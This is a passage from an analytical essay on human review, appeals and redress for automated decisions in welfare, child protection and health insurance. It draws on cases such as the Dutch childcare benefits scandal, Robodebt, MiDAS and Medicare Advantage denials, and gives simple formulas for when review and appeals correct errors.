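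The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a statistical score from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home within two years. Because of a fault, the software miscalculated some inputs, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low.

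*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the scores staff should have seen with their decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The study is more convincing than a laboratory task because experienced people were making real decisions. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The study is less informative about errors in the model itself, because a "correct" score was what the tool would have produced without the fault, and that may still have been a poor prediction for the child.

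Discrimination seems to be harder for reviewers to correct. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied it for the European Commission's research centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

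The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though the participants' own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

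The results may differ because each group could see different things. A hotline worker can tell that a score of 3 does not match a caller's description of a serious injury. But a loan officer who sees a woman's application with a recommendation to refuse cannot tell that the system would have accepted a man with the same finances. A statistician with access to the whole file would have to compare many cases to find that out.

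Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues discuss, fits this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the gap was largest on tasks that involved decisions. Adding a human made results worse when the AI was better than the human, but the combination did better when the human was at least as good as the AI. A reviewer therefore seems to need an advantage over the software, such as information it lacks.

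### When review does more good than harm

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and reverses 30% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. This corrects 30 decisions but introduces 45 new errors, so 115 decisions are wrong after the review. The number of errors rises even though the reviewer is six times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, because the software made nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones.

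Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors if

e × c > (1 − e) × f,

which is the same as

e > f / (c + f).

This reviewer improves the results only if more than about 14% of the decisions are wrong (0.05 / 0.35). If 10% are wrong, it is better to leave the decisions alone. If 20% are wrong, then out of every 1,000 decisions the reviewer corrects 60 wrong ones and wrongly changes 40 right ones.

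As software becomes more accurate, reviewers must make fewer mistakes of their own for review to reduce errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer corrects 30% of those, review reduces errors only if the reviewer reverses fewer than about 0.3% of the correct decisions. The state's own review overturned most of MiDAS's automatic fraud findings, so even a careless reviewer would have reduced the number of errors. But an agency should stop using software that is wrong that often.

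It also matters which decisions go to the reviewer. Suppose the 1,000 decisions consist of 800 approvals, 40 of them wrong, and 200 refusals, 60 of them wrong. The next table compares reviewing every decision with reviewing only the refusals.

| | All 1,000 reviewed | Only the 200 refusals reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Share wrong before review | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong decisions mended | 30 | 18 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 45 | 7 |
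| Wrongful refusals left (60 before) | 80 | 42 |
| Wrongful approvals left (40 before) | 35 | 47 |
| **All wrong decisions left (100 before)** | **115** | **89** |

Reviewing every decision raises the number of wrongful refusals from 60 to 80, because the reviewer turns 38 correct approvals into refusals. Reviewing only the refusals lowers it to 42, with the same reviewer doing a fifth of the work. Seven more people then get money they are not entitled to, but this usually does less harm than leaving someone without an income. If a wrongful approval counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as five, reviewing only the refusals lowers the total from 340 to 257, while reviewing every decision raises it to 435.

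These figures assume that the reviewer is equally accurate with both kinds of case. No agency or company discussed so far has published c and f for its reviewers. To measure them, someone has to establish the right answers independently, including for decisions that reviewers did not change.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefits to parents, used a machine-learning model to give each application a risk score. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the officials received no information about why an application had scored so high.

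An official in that position knew that the computer had flagged a family, but not whether the reason was an unusual number of childcare hours or a foreign passport. The official could search the file for something wrong but not check whether the flag was reasonable. That makes a bad flag hard to dismiss, so c is likely to be low. It also gives the official a reason to treat any small irregularity as confirmation.

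Under the rules of the time, a small irregularity could ruin a family financially. If a family received €15,000 for childcare and could not prove that it had paid the last €500 of its own contribution, the tax authority could demand the whole €15,000 back. Tens of thousands of parents got into serious trouble through such demands and wrongful fraud accusations, and the Dutch government resigned over this in January 2021. The country's data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

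The software was only one of the causes. Officials also opened fraud investigations that did not start with a risk score, and the all-or-nothing demands for repayment came from how the authorities and courts read the law. A fully informed reviewer who found the missing €500 might still have sent the demand. The model made people without Dutch nationality more likely to be subjected to this harsh policy.

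If the system had listed its reasons, an official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" among them could have objected. The lending and hiring experiment suggests that many would not have, especially under pressure to find fraud. But the list would have created a record for auditors, journalists and judges, who had fewer reasons to accept citizenship as a criterion. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, which would make a score with no reasons attached hard to defend.

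### Designs for human review

Employers can ask reviewers to record a reason for each override. Supervisors can then check the reasons and more easily spot employees who override because of prejudice. Allegheny County's staff overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest extra requirement does not necessarily prevent useful corrections. But that study did not compare overrides with and without a duty to give reasons, and the example of the American judges shows that a power to depart from a score can make outcomes less equal.

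Busy employees will be tempted to agree with the software if only disagreeing takes extra effort. CSG's plan for Michigan had this flaw, since examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. An agency could also require a short reason for following the software, at least for refusals. The reason would have to mention a fact from the file, or staff would soon paste in the same sentence every time.

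A second design lets software approve but leaves every refusal to a person. In the example above, this design reduced wrongful refusals from 60 to 42. California's SB 1120 and Medicare's WISeR pilot follow it for refusals on medical grounds. The physicians' review in Texas seems to have been genuine, but PxDx formally had the same design, and its doctors signed refusals in bulk. Requiring a person to make each refusal therefore protects people only if the reviewer has time to read the case and no financial reason to refuse.

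*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the idea to humanitarian aid. Its software ranks households in a queue for human review and may never reject anyone. But if the money runs out halfway down the queue, the people below that point get nothing, although neither the software nor a person has refused them. Nowak cites a cash programme in Togo in which a machine learning model ranked households from mobile phone data to find the poorest. In rural areas, it missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach. A reviewer who started at the top of that list might never have seen them. Nowak's system has so far been trained only on an invented population, so there is no evidence of how it would work in practice.

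Random audits can measure the error rate and find discrimination that can't be seen in any single case. A reviewer takes a random sample of decisions, works out the right result for each without seeing the software's, and compares the two. The audit does not help people whose decisions weren't sampled.

It is also cheap. With a random sample of n decisions, the margin of error for a share p is about

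1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95% margin of error for a random sample of 400 decisions is at most 4.9 percentage points, however many decisions the system makes. In South Africa, nobody has published the share of refused grant applicants whom the bank test wrongly excludes. Auditors could estimate that share to within five points if they sampled 400 refused applicants, reached nearly all of them and established their real incomes.

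There is good evidence that checking a sample can uncover errors. The American inspector general found this way that 13% of refused Medicare Advantage requests had met the rules. It is less certain that organisations act on the results, since an audit report can be as easy to ignore as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt were. An agency that audits itself may also judge decisions by its own mistaken rule. For example, an audit of Robodebt that checked whether the computer had divided correctly by 26 would have found very few errors.

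Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to stop using a high-risk system if they have reason to think it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Banks have a lighter duty to monitor their systems, because they can meet it by following the governance rules for financial institutions.

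The duty does not apply until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. In Michigan, switching off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings prevented further accusations, but the agency took nearly two years to do it. An organisation that judges its own system can usually find a reason to wait, so the duty would be stronger with a fixed trigger, such as an independent audit finding that more than 5% of refusals were wrong.

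The effect of a suspension also depends on what the software does. Stopping a system that raises debts against people lets them keep their money. If South Africa stopped its monthly checks without another way to approve payments, about 8 million people could lose their grants. A sensible rule would be to keep paying everyone the system approved the month before.

Green's proposal applies earlier than any of these designs. He proposes that an agency publish a written justification before it adopts an algorithm, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public approval before using the system. He argues that an agency should not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or does not suit the task, even with a human reviewer.

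This proposal is untested, and it relies on officials to write honest justifications. The officials who prepared Robodebt's proposal for Cabinet left out income averaging. Publication would at least have let welfare lawyers read the proposal before the first letters were sent. An agency can gather the required evidence by mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' normal work for a few weeks and counting what share of the wrong decisions they reverse, and what share of the right ones. It can use these two figures to calculate the error rate above which its own reviewers would help, then check whether its software exceeds that rate before the software's decisions affect anyone.

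## Appeal and redress: who uses them and what they correct

An agency can choose which decisions its own reviewers check, but an appeal starts only if the affected person brings one. Suppose an agency issues N refusals and a share e of them are wrong. If a share a of the people it wrongly refused appeal, and a share s of those appeals succeed, the number of wrongful refusals left is

N × e × (1 − a × s).

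If 20% of 100,000 refusals are wrong, there are 20,000 wrongful refusals. If 10% of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 1,600 refusals and leave 18,400 in place. Although most of these appeals succeed, they correct only 8% of the errors.

| Change to the example | Errors corrected on appeal | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 18,400 |
| Every wrongly refused person who appeals wins | 2,000 | 18,000 |
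| Twice as many appeal | 3,200 | 16,800 |
| The agency makes half as many errors | 800 | 9,200 |

Better appeal judges would make little difference here, because 90% of the errors never reach them. The formula also treats the 1,600 people who won their appeals as unharmed, though some may have waited months for money or treatment.

### How often patients appeal

The most useful recent figures come from American health insurance, though they cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF also studied plans that people buy for themselves on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace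 Plans in 2024* (2026).

| 2024 | Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment | Marketplace plans, in-network bills after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in whole or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 85 million (19%) |
| Share of refusals appealed | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 80.7% | about 35% |
| Share of all refusals reversed on appeal | 9.3% | about 0.1% |

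The marketplace success rate is approximate because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed refusals, but its counts (165,863 of 262,982) give 63%.

The two columns describe different disputes. A Medicare Advantage patient who appeals usually still needs the treatment, and a doctor has already asked for it. Many marketplace claims are refused over paperwork problems, such as duplicate or late filing, and only 5% of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity. A clinic can also correct a faulty bill and resend it without an appeal. The 0.3% appeal rate therefore doesn't mean that nearly everyone with a good case gave up, but it does suggest that Cigna's estimate for PxDx, that 5% of patients would appeal, was not too low.

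Appeal and success rates also differ widely between insurers. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, and the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The 80.7% reversal rate covers only Medicare Advantage refusals that were appealed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it doesn't show that four in five of all refusals are wrong. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had, because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked documents.

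According to the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016. The office's 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, found that 13% of prior authorisation refusals were wrongful, based on a random sample of 250 that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019.

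Even if 75% of appeals succeed, it is possible that only 13% of all refusals are wrong. Suppose 130 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 60 of those patients appeal and win, and 20 of the other 870 appeal and lose, the reversal rate is 60/80, or 75%. The rate would also be 75% if 500 refusals were wrong but still only 60 patients won their appeals and 20 lost. Appeals leave 70 wrongful refusals standing in the first case and 440 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to check a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed.

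Insurers reversed about 3% of the prior authorisation refusals in the inspector general's sample, according to Advisory Board (2022), a health care research firm. Even if every reversal corrected a wrongful refusal, about 10 in every 13 wrongful refusals in the sample would have stood.

A low reversal rate is equally ambiguous, as the 98% failure rate of South Africa's grant appeals showed.

### Why people do not appeal

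Some people can't appeal because they learn of the decision only after the deadline, as happened to some of those accused through MiDAS. Others don't know they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

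People who receive a notice without reasons, such as the ones Robodebt produced, cannot tell what to dispute. Short deadlines make appealing even harder, particularly for people who are ill or have dementia.

Appeals also take time and money. If a patient has an even chance of overturning a $200 bill, the appeal is worth $100 on average. Someone who would lose a day's pay to collect the medical records may do better to give up. Benefit claimants usually have more at stake but fewer resources for an appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments in New York, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that people who have lost their income must concentrate on getting through each day, which makes it harder for them to challenge the welfare office.

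Fear of retaliation is harder to measure. A claimant who disputes one month's payment may worry that officials will look more closely at all the others.

These obstacles overlap, and the surveys do not show how much each contributes. An agency could find out by sending a letter with full reasons and a pre-filled appeal form to a random half of the people it refuses, sending its usual letter to the rest, and comparing how many in each group appeal and how many win.

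### Experiments on the chance to contest

Researchers have mostly tested whether a right to appeal makes a decision seem fairer, rather than whether it corrects errors. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated a fictional customer after it refused her a loan for a house or a holiday.

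The researchers randomly varied three features of the bank's procedure. In some versions, Kim received an explanation of how each fact had counted and what would have changed the result. In some, an employee checked cases in which the software's confidence was low. Kim also had either no appeal, the chance to object and add information before the same system decided again, or a fresh decision by a new human reviewer on the existing file.

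Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer. Either kind of appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer, by about the same amount. Having an employee check the original decision had no detectable effect. This is some evidence that people value a way to correct a decision more than a general assurance that a person is involved.

The appeals did less to convince participants that Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of Kim's chance to express a view was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the right to add information and −0.65 with a new reviewer. The evidence on fairness is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

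Every participant read that the bank had refused the loan, and nobody saw the result of an appeal, so the experiment can't be used to estimate a or s. An appeal form that never changed a decision might have received the same ratings, so a rise in perceived fairness doesn't show that an agency's appeals work.

In a preliminary study of 58 people, 28 said they would want to contest the factors behind the decision or the weights given to them, and 10 said they would want to contest the use of AI. An ordinary appeal rarely allows either challenge, because the reviewer usually checks only whether the agency applied its rule correctly to the person's facts.

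In a separate study, Yurrita and others interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees wanted help understanding and contesting a decision, and they wanted the right people to take responsibility for it. An appeal link in a refusal letter would meet few of these needs.

### Payment while the appeal is pending

*Goldberg v. Kelly* concerned whether welfare recipients were entitled to a full hearing before their payments stopped. New York City could stop payments after seven days' notice. Recipients could send a written statement to a senior official before then, but they could speak and question witnesses only at a hearing held after the payments had stopped.

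The Supreme Court held that the constitution required a hearing first, because an eligible person might otherwise lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The city also had to give its reasons, let the recipient speak and question adverse witnesses, and provide an impartial decision-maker who had not taken part in the original decision. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to pay for one.

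Continued payment costs money. Suppose 100 people appeal against the loss of $500 a month, the appeals take two months, and 60 of the 100 are entitled to the benefit. The state pays the other 40 a total of

40 × 2 × $500 = $40,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state would probably never recover such payments, because the recipients would have no money to repay them. In return, the 60 eligible people avoid two months without income. Deciding faster is the cheapest way to reduce the bill, since a one-month procedure would halve it. New York's own rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more working days, but the parties conceded at oral argument that the state did not meet these limits.

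Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to pay people, including some who had committed fraud, money it had never owed them. He predicted that officials would protect themselves by investigating every new applicant exhaustively, leaving people in need destitute for longer before they received anything. Continued payment could also encourage weak appeals, because even a hopeless one would bring another month or two of benefit.

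Black's prediction about new applicants is plausible, but he offered no evidence of how large the effect would be. The weak appeals matter less if hearings are quick. Still, the rule protects only people who already receive a benefit, because a new applicant has no payment to continue. The Court also limited the rule six years later, when it declined to require the same kind of hearing before the government stops disability benefits.

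The equivalent protection for debts is to suspend collection during the appeal. This would have let Grant Bauserman keep his tax refund while Michigan considered his evidence. However, agencies would recover genuine debts later, and some debtors may spend the money in the meantime.

### Proof, new evidence and independence

An agency that bears the burden of proof has to pay staff to obtain payslips and question employers. But claimants sometimes hold the only evidence, such as a record of cash wages, and could win by staying silent. A reasonable rule would require the agency to produce evidence for its specific claim before the claimant has to answer it. A mismatch between annual and fortnightly income figures would not be enough.

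Organisations do not always use the evidence they already have. Reviewers at the HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers had refused some requests, saying that documents were missing, even though the medical records in the file were sufficient. Asking those patients for more paperwork would only have delayed their treatment.

Allowing new evidence on appeal helps people who were refused because of a missing document or a misread bank deposit, but it makes each case take longer. Critics may also fear that applicants will put little effort into the first application, though that objection is weak if the original form had no space for the evidence, as in South Africa. Many people would also need to give their evidence orally, which adds further cost. The judges in *Goldberg* thought written statements were unrealistic for most welfare recipients, who could not write them effectively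 or get professional help.

New evidence is useful only if the reviewer can act on it, as the limits on reviews of Australian home care levels show.

Independent reviewers have less reason to defend the first decision. It took an outside reviewer to reverse Cigna's refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test. But outsiders have to be paid, and they may know the programme less well or decide similar cases differently.

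The bigger problem is that few cases reach external review. Patients usually have to lose an appeal to the insurer first. At least 5,881 marketplace claims went to an external appeal in 2024, or about 7 for every 100,000 in-network refusals. Sending first appeals straight to an independent body would give more people an outside review, but it would cost more because that body would have to handle simple mistakes that the insurer could correct itself.

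### Correcting every similar case

A successful appeal can reveal a fault that affected thousands of others. In the opening example, suppose that 5,000 of the 20,000 wrongful refusals come from one outdated wage file. Individual appeals would correct 8% of these, or 400. If the agency instead uses the first success to find and correct all 5,000, and appeals correct 8% of the other 15,000, the number left is

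15,000 × 0.92 = 13,800.

That is 4,600 fewer than remain with individual appeals alone, even though no more people appeal and the judges are no better. The search is easier for automated decisions than for human ones because the agency can list every case that used the same file or rule.

The agency would have to pay for the search and the back payments. Some of the 5,000 may also be ineligible for another reason, and a single appeal decision may be wrong. An agency that disputes the decision could appeal to a higher body within a fixed time, and correct all the cases if it loses or does not appeal. After Australia's welfare department lost Robodebt appeals, it neither challenged the rulings nor corrected all the affected cases.

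Automated decisions can be corrected en masse if political pressure is strong enough. After protests over British school exam grades adjusted by an algorithm, the exam boards withdrew all the algorithm's results and used grades based on teachers' assessments. This happened quickly because students all got their results at about the same time and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. People refused individually by an agency seldom have these advantages.

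### Group lawsuits, ombudsmen and withdrawal

A group lawsuit can help people who would never appeal alone. It also spreads the cost of lawyers and experts, who can examine the whole system and not just one person's file. But it is slow, and a settlement may leave people out, as the MiDAS settlement did.

Complaining to an ombudsman is free, and an ombudsman can investigate how a whole system works. But ombudsmen usually can't force an agency to change, and they depend on officials for information. Australia's Ombudsman faced these limits with both Robodebt and the home care algorithm.

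The most thorough remedy is to stop using the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn, in areas including benefits, health care, policing and social media. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them. This 60% is not a success rate for campaigns in general, because the study included only cases with enough public information and counted a product as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it.

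Most of the 24 systems ended because their owners chose to stop them, often after publicity. Oregon's human services department dropped a tool that screened child abuse reports about two weeks after a critical news story, although the project had been running for four years. Outside audits were also effective. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.

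Courts could force unwilling owners to stop, but this took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care budgets had been cut by an algorithm spent about 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to obtain a settlement. That is far more than one claimant could afford, but modest if it protects thousands of people.

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them. A chatbot's users can see a bad answer and share it, and its owner can switch it off the same day. Benefits software is harder to remove because other procedures depend on it. After a court invalidated the algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care, officials had to train human assessors to replace it. Agencies could make this easier by keeping a tested manual procedure, but they would have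 to maintain staff and skills they might never need.

Withdrawing a system prevents new errors, but in most cases where an organisation abandoned a system already in use, it did not reconsider the old decisions. Idaho was an exception because the settlement guaranteed people their original budgets. In Arkansas, three plaintiffs shared $460,000, while hundreds of others whose care the same algorithm had cut received no compensation. An order to stop using a system should therefore also require the agency to reopen the decisions the system has already made.
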